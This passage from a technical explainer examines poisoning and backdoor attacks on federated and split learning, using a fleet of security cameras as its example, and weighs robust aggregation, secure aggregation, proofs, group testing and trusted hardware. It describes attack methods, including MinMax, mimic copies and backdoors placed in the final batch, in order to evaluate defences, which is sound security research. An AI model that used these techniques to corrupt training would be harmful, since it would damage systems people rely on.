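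The trimmed mean may be less accurate without an attack than its results suggest. In the same paper's tests on handwritten digits without attackers, the trimmed mean's accuracy matches plain averaging to the second decimal place in all four settings, so the rule was probably trimming nothing. A company doesn't know whether it is under attack, so it would have to trim in every round.

The results were worse when clients reported after every training step instead of every 50. With photographs split unevenly among clients, the median and Krum then had 10% accuracy without an attacker, while plain averaging reached 81%. The trimmed mean also fell to 10% under each of the six attacks.

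A larger benchmark allows a check on these findings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Their uneven data were less extreme than those of Li and colleagues. These are average accuracies against model poisoning attacks, in per cent, with clients that took several training steps per round:

| Rule | Digits, even | Digits, uneven | Photographs, even | Photographs, uneven |
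|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Median | 85.9 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1 | 48.8 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 45.8 | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| FLTrust | 93.3 | 90.8 | 72.7 | 70.8 |

The trimmed mean and Krum performed worse than plain averaging when digit data were divided unevenly among devices. Uneven division hardly affected the median or the trimmed mean on photographs, so the damage depends on the task as well as on how the data are divided. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that almost no robust defence is available for uneven data. The main exception is FLTrust, which relies on the server's own trusted data.

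The benchmark also includes the MinMax attack, which exploits variation among honest updates. The attacker makes the malicious update as harmful as possible while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Greater variation among honest updates therefore lets the attacker do more damage without standing out. When clients reported after every step on the digits, average accuracy across the defences under this attack was 87.2% with even data and 27.6% with uneven data. The corresponding figures without an attack were 96.9% and 93.7%.

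*ProDiGy* (2025) also found large losses in accuracy when three of ten clients were malicious and the photographs were unevenly divided. Apart from the paper's own new rule, the robust rules often did no better than guessing under their worst attack.

Exact comparisons between such papers are unreliable. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, complain that researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing them, attack settings and measures. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers have studied differences in the appearance and quality of the data, which matter for cameras, much less than differences in categories or amounts.

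### Backdoors on uneven data

Uneven data can also hinder an attacker. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in models that classify handwritten characters, photographs and the sentiment of tweets. They varied how many categories each client held, from all to one. The fewer categories a client had, the less often the backdoor worked, and the more its success varied between runs. They attribute this to clients with few categories learning the peculiarities of their own data so strongly that these mask the trigger.

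The number of compromised clients and the amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on the attacks' success in these tests. The mix of categories in the poisoned data mattered more, and backdoors worked better when that mix resembled the whole system's data. An attacker who doesn't know the overall mix may therefore choose a less effective one. But these experiments assumed a very strong attacker, with half the clients in each round malicious.

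The protection largely disappeared once the attacker adapted. A client trains on its pictures in small batches, and Zawad and colleagues had first spread the poisoned pictures evenly across them. When they put all the poisoned pictures in the last batch, no clean batches followed to weaken the backdoor before the client sent its update. The backdoor then worked much more reliably, especially on very uneven data, even though the poisoned pictures made up only 0.2% of the training data.

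Uneven data also made malicious clients harder to find. Zawad and colleagues compared the direction of each client's last layer with that of the previous shared model. As the data became more uneven, honest clients moved further from the shared model, until some looked more suspicious than the malicious ones.

The 2025 benchmark shows both effects on handwritten digits. The figures are the average success rates of its backdoor and label-flipping attacks, in per cent, so lower is better for the defender:

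| Rule | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| Krum | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| FLAME | 6.3 | 40.3 |
| FLTrust | 21.0 | 13.8 |

FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the majority group, limits the updates' length and adds random noise. Uneven data made the attacks somewhat less successful against an undefended system but much more successful against Krum and FLAME. If a company uses either of those defences, variety among its cameras would therefore make the attacks more likely to succeed.

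### Mixing updates before comparing them

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing. The coordinator shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to those averages. Buckets of two halve the variance between honest inputs, because averaging mixes unusual updates with ordinary ones. The company needs no extra data, but it needs an upper estimate of the fraction of clients that are compromised to choose the bucket size.

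Bigger buckets also let each malicious gateway spoil more honest updates. With ten malicious gateways out of 100 and buckets of two, at most ten of the 50 buckets contain a malicious update, so at least 40 contain only honest ones. With buckets of ten, each bucket has a 67% chance of containing at least one malicious update. If the malicious gateways send enormous numbers, they will usually control the median.

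The method was tested against a "mimic" attack, in which all the malicious clients copy one honest client's update. A filter cannot recognise the copies as false, because they are identical to a genuine update. The copied client simply gets too much weight. The researchers trained a digit classifier with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and gave the honest clients different digits:

| Rule | Accuracy under attack | With buckets of two |
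|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Bucketing helped every robust rule, but none of them did better than plain averaging against this attack. The robust rules are worth using only because the company can't be sure an attacker will be this restrained.

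Zhang and colleagues found that bucketing had the lowest average accuracy of all the defences they tested against model poisoning, 38.5% on digits and 41.1% on photographs. But they describe applying the robust rule inside each bucket, whereas the original method, by Karimireddy and colleagues, averages inside each bucket and applies the rule to the results. If Zhang and colleagues' code matches their description, the low scores don't show how the original method would perform.

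Bucketing also does not solve the problem of the ten gateways that report 1. Depending on the bucket size, the median of the buckets will tend towards 0 or 0.1, and the coordinator needs information from outside the updates to determine which is right.

### A small set of trusted data

One source of such information is a set of pictures that the company has collected and checked itself. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own data in each round and compares the direction of every client's update with its own. If the angle between them is θ, the client's weight is

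max(0, cos θ)

An update in the same direction as the server's own has weight 1, one at an angle of 60 degrees to it has weight 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more has weight 0. The server also scales every update to the length of its own, so a malicious client gains nothing by sending a very large one.

This method doesn't need an honest majority, and it lost little accuracy on uneven data in the benchmark. But in those tests, the server's data had the same distribution as the clients' data. To match that, the security company would need verified pictures of night shifts, snow, stairwells and loading docks in realistic proportions. If those pictures included no snow, an update from a snowy site might point in a direction unrelated to the server's update and get almost no weight.

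In the example of the 100 gateways, a technician could collect checked pictures at one of the ten night sites. If honest training on them gave a value near 1, the other nine reports would become plausible. If it gave 0, the company would have reason to investigate. This takes far less work than collecting all the data, if the company knows which kinds of site to sample.

Zawad and colleagues tested a different use of trusted data. Because any client might be malicious, their server briefly retrained every client's model on a balanced, trusted dataset before averaging. Backdoor success fell from 76% to 26% on photographs, from 96% to 21% on handwritten characters and from 100% to 36% on tweets. However, the trusted dataset was a tenth the size of the total data. If each of the 10,000 cameras held 1,000 pictures, the company would need a million trusted pictures of its own and would have to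 retrain 10,000 models per round.

### A record of each client's past

A coordinator that can recognise clients from one round to the next can compare a camera's update with its earlier ones. Averaging a client's updates over several rounds removes much of the random variation from training on small batches. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client compute this running average itself and send it, a method they call worker momentum.

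Momentum doesn't remove lasting differences between clients. After 500 rounds, an honest night site will still report 1, and so will a malicious gateway that imitates it. The tests in *ProDiGy* fit this, since momentum did not consistently make the robust rules more reliable on uneven data.

Centered clipping needs only the previous round's combined update. The coordinator measures how far each new update differs from it, scales down any difference that exceeds a set limit, and averages the results. Unusual clients keep some influence because the rule doesn't discard their updates. In the mimic test, it reached 91.5% accuracy without bucketing, far better than Krum or the median. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, its accuracy fell to 10% under attacks that used very large updates. Clipping should contain such attacks, so their limit was probably set too high. Karimireddy and colleagues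 acknowledge that the right limit depends on how much honest updates vary, and leave choosing it automatically to future work.

FoolsGold, the defence that looks for clients with suspiciously similar updates, adds up each client's updates over many rounds before comparing them. Honest clients with different data should differ more than copies controlled by one attacker, so variety among honest clients should help the method. In the benchmark with digits split unevenly between clients, FoolsGold averaged 81.1% when clients reported after every step, compared with 47.0% for plain averaging. When clients took several steps before reporting, it averaged only 41.5%, below plain averaging. Honest cameras of the same kind in similar car parks could also look like copies.

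Simply recording which clients take part in each round may also help. Zawad and colleagues made each client wait a minimum number of rounds between turns, so that further training had time to remove a backdoor. Raising the wait from ten to 20 rounds cut the backdoor's success rate on handwritten characters from 87% to 16%. But with 179 clients and 17 per round, the server would run out of eligible clients in the eleventh round, so it is unclear how the experiment enforced the longer wait. The camera company could enforce it by using 500 of its 10,000 cameras per round.

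For fixed cameras, past updates are most useful for noticing sudden changes. If a camera's updates resemble those of its neighbours for six months and then change overnight, the company has a reason to check it. But the first snowfall would cause a similar change at many honest sites.

### Comparing like with like

The company could also compare night sites only with other night sites. Its installation records show which cameras are outdoors, which use infrared and which region each is in. If all the night sites in the example report 1, the ten reports look normal, but they look suspicious if the ten gateways serve ordinary daytime offices.

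The comparison is reliable only if the records are accurate, and small groups are easier to take over. An attacker would need 51 of 100 gateways for a majority of the whole system, but only six for a majority of a group of ten. If those ten are the only night sites, an attacker who controls six of them could decide what the model learns about the night.

Many defences form groups from the updates alone, so they need no installation records. ClippedClustering and FLAME keep the largest group and reject the rest. This assumes that any separate group is malicious, but honest night cameras could also form one. An attacker can also craft updates that will be placed in the group it wants to influence. Li and colleagues describe an attack on their own rule in which the malicious updates stay just close enough to the largest honest group to be averaged with it.

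Nearest-neighbour mixing, a gentler use of similarity, replaces each update with an average of the updates most like it before the coordinator applies a robust rule. Dang and colleagues judge that mixing and bucketing only partly offset the effect of uneven data. However, Allouah and colleagues combined mixing with the trimmed mean and successfully trained a simple regression model under four attacks, even though three of the ten clients were malicious and each honest client had only one data point. Training on real data can therefore be easier to defend than the worst-case bounds imply.

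### The only cameras that see snow

A filter can mistakenly admit a malicious update or exclude an honest one. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cameras are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly excluding 5% of the honest ones. It excludes 90 malicious cameras and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the excluded cameras are honest. Exclusion is therefore weak evidence that a particular camera is malicious, and the same uncertainty applies when the company investigates a model already in use.

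The filter selects cameras for being unusual, so the 495 honest ones won't be a random sample. If they include all 200 cameras that see snow, the finished model might miss 40% of intruders in snow instead of 10%. If those cameras record 2% of all intruders, the overall miss rate would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. The company could consider that small rise acceptable for the sake of security, while customers at the snowy sites would have a much worse alarm system.

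Karimireddy and colleagues observed this effect with no attacker present. They trained a digit classifier on 20 clients, using data in which each successive digit was rarer than the one before. Accuracy was 98.8% with plain averaging, 80.4% with the median and 89.9% with Krum. The median and Krum models had learned only the two or three most common digits, and they presumably scored as high as they did because the test images were just as unbalanced.

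Exclusion can also perpetuate itself. If the filter removes the snowy cameras' updates in every round, the shared model doesn't learn to handle snow and keeps making large errors on their pictures. The cameras then keep sending unusual updates, which the filter keeps removing. An attacker who wants the alarms to fail at those sites might be able to use the mimic attack instead of a backdoor, since copies of one ordinary client's update make every unusual client look more isolated.

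The company can reduce this harm by capping the length of unusual updates instead of rejecting them. A cap lets 200 snowy cameras influence the model together, while a single malicious camera can do little. It also lets 200 malicious cameras influence the model if they agree with one another, so the company has to decide whether excluding honest cameras or admitting malicious ones would do more harm. It should also measure accuracy separately for snow, night and other conditions, and record how often the filter excludes each type of site. If the filter removes half the cameras in one mountain region, a technician can visit one of them before the company blames an attacker. These checks all require the company to know which camera sent each update, and secure aggregation is designed to hide that.

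## What the coordinator loses when updates are kept secret

The pictures stay on the cameras, but an update can reveal them. Someone who has the shared model and one camera's update can search for pictures that would have produced that update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstructed sensitive training data in this way. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the coordinator only the sum of the updates, but it also hides the differences between cameras' updates that most poisoning filters rely on.

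### Three cameras and their masks

Suppose cameras A, B and C must add up their updates of 1, 1 and 10 without revealing them. Each pair shares a secret random number, called a mask: 63 for A and B, 28 for A and C, and 91 for B and C. One camera in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The cameras calculate modulo 100, adding or subtracting hundreds until the result is between 0 and 99.

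| Camera | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +63 +28 | 92 |
| B | 1 | −63 +91 | 29 |
| C | 10 | −28 −91 | 91 |

The messages add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100, which is the sum of the real updates. Updates of 4, 4 and 4 also add up to 12, and with masks of 63, 25 and 88 they would have produced the same three messages. Without the masks, the coordinator cannot tell whether camera C's update was ten times as large as the others or the same size.

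Real systems mask every parameter and use a much larger modulus. Lycklama and colleagues found that setting up the masks among 100 clients takes each client only 24 milliseconds of computation and nine kilobytes of traffic per round. If a camera loses its connection during a round, its masks no longer cancel, so the clients exchange backup information beforehand that lets the others reconstruct the missing masks.

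The masks also give an attacker a new way to do damage. A hacked camera can make the whole sum meaningless by using a different mask from the one it agreed on. The original protocol for federated learning guarantees that updates stay private, but not that the sum is correct.

### Which checks stop working

When updates are kept secret, the coordinator can't use the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, FLTrust or FoolsGold, which all need individual updates. It also can't shrink overlong updates itself. It could ask the cameras to shrink their own, but an attacker who controls a camera would skip that step.

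The coordinator can still test the finished model on trusted pictures or search it for backdoors. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists other defences that need only the sum of the updates. For example, the coordinator can apply only the largest parameter changes in the sum, or limit the sum's length and add noise. It can also train several models on random subsets of clients and take a vote among their predictions. These methods may weaken a backdoor, but they don't show which camera sent the poisoned update.

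How much the company loses depends on where the masks cancel. If they cancel among the 100 cameras of each gateway, the gateway can recover only the total of their updates, and the coordinator can still compare 100 totals. If they cancel only across the whole fleet, each camera is hidden among 10,000 instead of 100, but the coordinator receives one total and has nothing to compare it with. Dang and colleagues recommend that gateways screen individual updates for anomalies, which neither arrangement allows.

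### What noise does to weak signs of poisoning

Training data can leak even when an attacker sees only the combined models. Under certain conditions, the attack described in *SRATTA* (2023) recovers individual training samples from federated learning between organisations and works out which came from the same client.

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about any one participant. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two versions of the fleet's data that differ only in what one camera holds. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

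P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. Systems usually achieve this by limiting the length of each update and adding random noise.

Suppose a camera can change one parameter's value by at most 1, and the required noise has a standard deviation of 10. An honest coordinator can add this noise once to the sum of 10,000 updates, which typically puts the average off by 10/10,000, or 0.001. If the cameras don't trust the coordinator, each one has to add noise of 10 to its own update. The noise in the sum grows to 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, and the average is off by about 0.1. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe the same choice between adding excessive noise on every device and trusting the service provider to be honest. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so each camera can add noise of only 0.1, which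 brings the noise in the sum back to 10.

Noise on individual updates hides weak signs of poisoning. If a hacked camera pushes a parameter 1 higher than its neighbours do, noise of 10 hides the difference. Averaging the camera's updates over 100 rounds reduces the noise to 1, which is still as large as the difference. After 400 rounds the difference is twice the noise, but a 500-round training run is nearly over by then. The averaging also reveals more about honest cameras, so the company would have to count all those rounds when it calculates ε.

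The same definition limits what an attacker can achieve. Suppose ε is 0.1 for everything one camera sends during training, and δ is zero. If a backdoor would have a 1% chance of appearing in the finished model without the hacked camera, the camera can raise that chance to at most 1.1%. Ten hacked cameras can raise it to at most 2.7%. For 50 cameras, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Nguyen and colleagues' Mirai experiment fits this pattern, since a quarter of the gateways overcame a defense that combined a length limit with added noise.

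This protection also requires an honest party to enforce the limit. A hacked camera that is supposed to limit its own update and add its own noise can skip both steps.

Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against backdoors with rare triggers, because it makes unusual examples harder for a model to memorise. Snow is also unusual in the fleet's pictures, so the noise would probably make the model worse at recognising intruders in snow.

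### Proofs that an update is within a limit

A camera can prove that its hidden update obeys a rule, such as a limit on the update's values. It first sends a commitment, a number computed from the update that reveals nothing about it but prevents the camera from switching to a different update later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the coordinator that the committed values are within the limit and reveals nothing else.

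If the limit is 5, camera C can't produce a valid proof for its 10, but it can still send 5 or 4. The proof doesn't show whether a 4 comes from real pictures, false labels or an attacker's calculation.

RoFL offers two kinds of limit, one on each parameter and one on the length of the whole update. The length limit is harder to enforce because the proofs also use modular arithmetic. Length depends on the sum of the squared values, and modulo 100 the square of 10 is 0, so a long update could appear short. The camera therefore also has to prove that every value is small.

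The coordinator can ask each client for the length of its update and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. This reveals one number per client, and false reports can't move the median far unless about half the clients send them.

Lycklama and colleagues tested a length limit on updates with one malicious client among the 30 or 40 in each round. The limit stopped attackers who took part only once, and those who took part in every round but targeted common inputs, for example by making the model read a 7 as a 1. It didn't stop persistent attackers who targeted rare inputs. A backdoor for sevens written in the European style worked half the time after 75 rounds, and one for aeroplanes in a particular airline's colours did so after 500.

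According to the paper, such persistence is unlikely in large phone systems, where the server picks clients at random. The cameras don't have that protection, although a single camera has far less weight than one of 30 clients. A length limit is poor protection for rare inputs such as the burglar's jacket.

Later systems differ in which rules they can check and what they do with cheats:

- *EIFFeL* supports any public rule that applies to one update at a time. The server could require each update to point roughly the same way as one computed from public data, much as FLTrust does. Each client splits its update and proof into shares and gives one to every other client, and together the clients check the proof under the server's supervision.
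- Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, check limits much as RoFL does. One version of their protocol aborts the round when it finds a cheat. Another finds and removes the cheats, which takes nine to 13 exchanges of messages with 1,000 clients.
- Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, need only three exchanges, however many clients there are. Each client encrypts its long update with a short key. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and a committee of clients helps it recover the sum of the keys, which unlocks only the total.

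Fewer exchanges matter because the server has to wait for slow devices in each one. The costs below come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable:

| System | Measured cost for one client and round | Invalid update |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,000 parameters: about 155 seconds on a large cloud machine or 480 to 510 on a small one; 51 to 75 MB uploaded | Server may have to abandon the round |
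| EIFFeL | 10,000 numbers, 100 clients: about 11 seconds; 132 MB of traffic | Removed |
| ACORN | 250,000 numbers: under 80 seconds | Round aborted or update removed, depending on the version |
| Armadillo | About 1.6 times the computation of the ACORN version that removes cheats | Removed |

RoFL's server also took about 19 seconds to check each client. At that rate, checking 10,000 cameras would take one machine about 53 hours per round, so the company would need many machines or far fewer cameras per round.

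Checking a random sample of parameters instead of all of them cuts the server's time to three seconds per client and the client's from 154 seconds to nine. The server picks the sample after the client has committed to its update, and the client then proves that those parameters are within the limit. If 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has roughly a one-in-100-million chance of missing them all. If only ten of the 262,000 do, that chance is about 87%, and nothing limits how large those ten are. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack through so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated. Sampling doesn't work for limits on the update's overall length, since a single oversized value could make the sum of squares wrap around.

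EIFFeL's overhead grows with the square of the number of clients, so it suits a gateway's 100 cameras better than the whole fleet. At 132 megabytes per camera, each gateway would carry about 13 gigabytes per round. The 132 megabytes is for a photograph classifier whose 273,000 parameters were compressed to 10,000 numbers, which lowered accuracy by about 7%. With 100 cameras, EIFFeL tolerates at most 32 malicious ones. If most cameras at a site are the same model, one firmware flaw could let an attacker compromise more than that.

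Roy Chowdhury and colleagues protect clients' privacy against a malicious server, but they also assume that the server won't deliberately accept bad updates. If the gateway acts as the server, a hostile gateway could accept them. The rule for checking updates is also public, so a hacked camera can test an update against it before sending it.

Requiring clients to prove things about their updates can weaken the case for privacy. Ma and colleagues point out that the usual way of proving secure aggregation private against a dishonest server then no longer works. RoFL and one version of ACORN claim privacy against such a server without a formal proof. Armadillo claims privacy only against a server that follows the protocol.

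Checks take far fewer resources if two or more independent servers share the work. *Prio* (2017) has each client split its value into random shares, one per server. A value of 4 might become 37 and 67, which add up to 4 modulo 100. The servers can jointly confirm that the value is in the permitted range without either learning what it is. But if the servers collude, they can read every client's value. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that this arrangement had been hard to set up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

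### Tests on overlapping groups

*FedGT* (2023) borrows an idea from medical laboratories, which pool blood samples and retest people only if their pool is positive. The server obtains the combined model of each group in a set of overlapping groups of clients, and a decoding algorithm infers which clients are probably malicious.

Suppose a gateway's 100 cameras are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, and secure aggregation runs separately for every row and column, giving the server 20 sums. If one camera is malicious and its poisoned update is strong enough to show in a sum of ten, one row and one column will look abnormal, and the malicious camera is the one they share. If two malicious cameras are in different rows and columns, the abnormal rows and columns cross at four cameras, two of which are honest.

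The method becomes less reliable as the number of attackers grows. If each camera has a 10% chance of being malicious, an honest camera has about a 38% chance of being in both a bad row and a bad column. That falls to under 1% if each camera has a 1% chance of being malicious. A better decoding algorithm could clear some suspects, but it would still be limited to the same 20 results.

Privacy also falls, because each update is now hidden in a group of ten instead of 100. In the first example, with three cameras, if the server learns the sum of every pair of updates, then updates of 1, 1 and 10 give sums of 2, 11 and 11, while updates of 4, 4 and 4 give 8, 8 and 8. The server can now recognise the unusual camera, but it can also use the sums to calculate every update exactly.

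FedGT allows group sizes from one client, which is ordinary federated learning, to all clients, which is full secure aggregation. It was tested on three image datasets with several kinds of data poisoning, in a cross-silo setting with few clients. In these experiments, FedGT identified malicious clients and kept the models accurate.

A group test can detect a problem only if it shows in the sum of the group's updates. Measuring accuracy on trusted pictures would reveal widespread false labels, but probably not a backdoor triggered by one particular jacket. A row of honest cameras in a snowy region might also fail the test.

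### Inspecting updates in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides a program's data even from the machine's owner. The cameras encrypt their updates so that only the protected program can read them. The program could then run the median, Krum or any other rule on the individual updates and release only the result.

The cameras have to check which program the server is running. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system that collects statistics from devices and publishes its program and the program's fingerprint for inspection. Before sending anything, each device checks that the running program has that fingerprint, that its settings are valid, and that the encryption key comes from the protected hardware. This is attestation in the opposite direction from the device checks described earlier, because here the camera checks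 the server.

Google's confidential federated computations, which Eichner and colleagues introduced, follow the same approach. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), devices can limit the server to a fixed set of approved programs. The main aim is privacy, and a company that wanted to screen for poisoned updates would have to build the filter into one of those programs.

In Gboard's current system, protected hardware does the training, so a hacked phone can still supply false records but can no longer submit a crafted update. The approved program on that hardware could check the records for poisoning, but employees couldn't look at a suspicious record unless the program was allowed to release it.

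Publishing the program lets attackers read the filter and design updates that pass it. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose every camera's data at once. A filter inside the hardware is no better than one outside it at distinguishing honest night sites from attackers.

### Do privacy and robustness conflict in principle?

For differential privacy without a trusted party, they do. Suppose the coordinator wants to know what share of the cameras saw snow. To protect its customer, each camera gives the true answer with a probability of 55% and the opposite answer with a probability of 45%. This corresponds to an ε of about 0.2. If r is the share of cameras that answer yes, the coordinator corrects for the noise with

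estimated share = (r − 0.45) / 0.10

Now suppose no honest camera saw snow, but an attacker controls 10% of the fleet and makes those cameras always answer yes. The expected share of yes answers is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505, so the coordinator estimates that 55% of the cameras saw snow. If all the cameras had reported truthfully without noise, the same attacker could have raised the estimate only to 10%. An honest fleet in which 55% saw snow would also produce 50.5% yes answers, so counting the yes answers doesn't reveal the attack. Asking the same question many times would expose the cameras that always say yes, but it would also reveal the honest cameras' true answers.

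Correcting for the noise helps the attacker because it multiplies false answers as well as true ones. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) presents a general theorem that when every client's messages are differentially private and some clients are malicious, no method can estimate an average with an error below a certain level. One part of that minimum error is proportional to d/(ε²n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of clients. Halving ε, which strengthens privacy, makes this part four times as large, while doubling the number of clients halves it. The best method known reaches the minimum, but achieving both privacy and robustness with little computation remains difficult.

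*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves a related limit for training a model. Part of the proof uses the same reasoning as the example of the 90 zeros and ten ones.

Both theorems set a minimum error, but it can be small if there are many clients, few attackers and little noise, so the theorems don't show that private training is defenceless. Limiting each client's influence helps both to protect privacy and to defend against attackers, as the example with the 1% backdoor shows.

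They also concern differential privacy, while secure aggregation only restricts who can see the updates while the result is being computed. In principle, clients and servers can compute any formula, including the median, on hidden inputs and reveal only the answer. Lycklama and colleagues reject this as too resource-intensive to be practical for federated learning, but their judgement is about current methods and could change.

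An earlier system called BREA runs a version of Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of them. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison implies that BREA needs a little over three minutes per round for 250 clients whose updates each contain 1,000 numbers, compared with ten seconds for EIFFeL. But EIFFeL can't run Krum, because it judges each update separately.

*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports that encryption and poison detection can work together on IoT devices. Its intrusion detector had an accuracy of up to 99.01%, and up to 50% of clients were malicious in its tests. The paper assumes that malicious clients don't collude with one another or with the server, an assumption that fails if the clients are part of a botnet. It also leaves to future work any attacks by the auditor that checks the updates.

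### What a battery-powered camera can afford

The example cameras run on mains power, but many outdoor cameras don't. A battery-powered camera has enough energy to mask an update, add noise to it or encrypt it for protected hardware, but not to compute RoFL's full proofs. At 477 seconds per round on the small test machine, 500 rounds would take 66 hours of computing. The shortcut greatly reduces the computing time, but the camera would still have to upload 51 megabytes per round, or about 25 gigabytes in all, and sending data by radio also drains the battery.

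Having each camera take part less often helps more. If the coordinator picks 100 of the 10,000 cameras each round, a camera takes part about five times in 500 rounds. It then needs about 40 minutes of computing for the full proofs and uploads about 255 megabytes, which may be acceptable if the camera can wait until it is charging.

| Repair | Battery-powered camera | Gateway | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
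| Proof of a limit (RoFL, ACORN, Armadillo) | Only if it takes part rarely | Yes, for its own total | Yes |
| Clients check one another (EIFFeL) | No, too much traffic | Could coordinate its mains-powered cameras, if it is trusted | Yes, with few participants |
| Overlapping groups (FedGT) | Possible, but it uploads once per group | Yes, with gateways as the clients | Yes, the setting FedGT tested |
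| Trusted hardware | Only has to encrypt and check the server | Yes, if it has a suitable processor | Yes |

A proof from a gateway covers only the total it sends, not whether the gateway added up its cameras' updates correctly. Trusted hardware in the gateway could solve this, because the cameras and the coordinator could both check which program does the adding. The company would have to replace or upgrade 100 gateways instead of 10,000 cameras.

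Organisations can run the heavier methods because they are few and have proper servers. With ten hospitals instead of 100 clients, EIFFeL's traffic per participant would fall to about a hundredth. But each hospital's update would be combined with only nine others, and if those nine hospitals pooled their updates, they could subtract them from the total and recover the tenth.

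## Dividing the model or the features instead of the records

A battery-powered camera may be too weak to train a whole network, but in split learning it trains only the first few layers. In vertical training, several organisations train one model using the data each holds about the same events. Most filters designed for federated learning don't fit either arrangement, because the server receives no updates to the whole model.

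### Split learning step by step

Engineers cut the network at a chosen layer and leave everything before the cut on the camera. In the plain version, training on a batch of pictures takes four steps:

1. The camera runs the pictures through its layers and sends the resulting numbers, the intermediate values, to the server together with the labels.
2. The server runs the remaining layers and compares the answers with the labels.
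3. The server works out the gradients, which show how the error would change with each number, and adjusts its own layers.
4. The server returns the gradient for the intermediate values, and the camera uses it to adjust the first layers.

Suppose each side has a single parameter. The camera multiplies its input, 2, by its parameter, 3, and sends the result, 6, to the server. The server multiplies 6 by its own parameter, 0.5, and gets 3, but the label is 1. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradient with respect to the value the camera sent is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. The server sends this gradient back, and the camera multiplies it by its input to get 2, the gradient for its own parameter. With a step size of 0.01, the camera lowers its parameter from 3 to 2.98. Neither side sends its parameter to the other, and the camera does not send its input.

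A U-shaped version keeps the labels on the client device as well. The client also holds the last layers, so the server sends its output back to the client, which computes the error and returns a gradient. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) used this version to train an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. The client held fewer than 15,000 of them, or about 0.13%.

| Party | What it sees | What it can corrupt |
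|---|---|---|
| Camera, plain version | Its pictures and labels, its first layers, the returned gradients | Intermediate values and labels |
| Camera, U-shaped version | The same, plus the last layers and the server's output | Intermediate values, labels and the gradients it sends to the server |
| Server, plain version | Intermediate values, labels and its own layers | Its own layers, the returned gradients and the final answers |
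| Server, U-shaped version | Intermediate values, the client's gradients and its own layers, but no labels | Its own layers, the returned gradients and the values it passes to the last layers |

In federated learning, a hacked camera has a copy of the whole model and can send any change to it. In split learning, the camera can influence the server's layers only through the values and gradients it sends, and it can't test an attack on the full model first because it has only some of the layers.

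However, clients in split learning usually train one after another on a single copy of the model. When one camera finishes, it passes its layers to the next. The server doesn't average the hacked camera's contribution with 9,999 others, so the next camera starts from the poisoned model. Later training by honest cameras may weaken the backdoor, so an attacker near the end of the queue has an advantage.

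Training on one camera at a time is also slow. If each camera took one minute, a pass through the fleet would take about seven days. A variant called SplitFed lets clients train in parallel and averages their layers.

### Checking clients that train in turn

In a federated round, every client starts from the same model, so the coordinator can compare their updates. In split learning, the second client starts with the model the first one has already trained. Two honest cameras with identical pictures could change the model differently, because the first has already corrected some of the errors the second would have.

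Waiting until the end of a pass to check for backdoors doesn't help. If a hacked camera is 100th in a queue of 10,000, the company then has to discard the work of the 9,900 cameras that followed. Dang and colleagues note more generally that dividing a model creates extra dependencies through which faults can spread.

Rieger and colleagues designed SafeSplit to check the model after each client's training session. The server keeps versions of its layers from the last N sessions, where N is the number of clients, and gives each version two scores. The first measures how far that session's change is from the most similar changes in other sessions, after a transformation that picks out broad patterns in the parameters. The second is based on how sharply the parameters changed direction. A version passes if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores. If the newest version fails, the server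 goes back to the latest one that passes, and the next client continues from there with the matching first and last layers.

The tests used ten clients, two of them malicious. The attackers controlled their own data, labels and error calculation. All figures are in per cent:

| Images and trigger | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, SafeSplit | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, SafeSplit |
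|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars in front of stripes | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, coloured rectangle | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| Clothing, white rectangle | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, coloured rectangle | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Traffic signs, coloured rectangle | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

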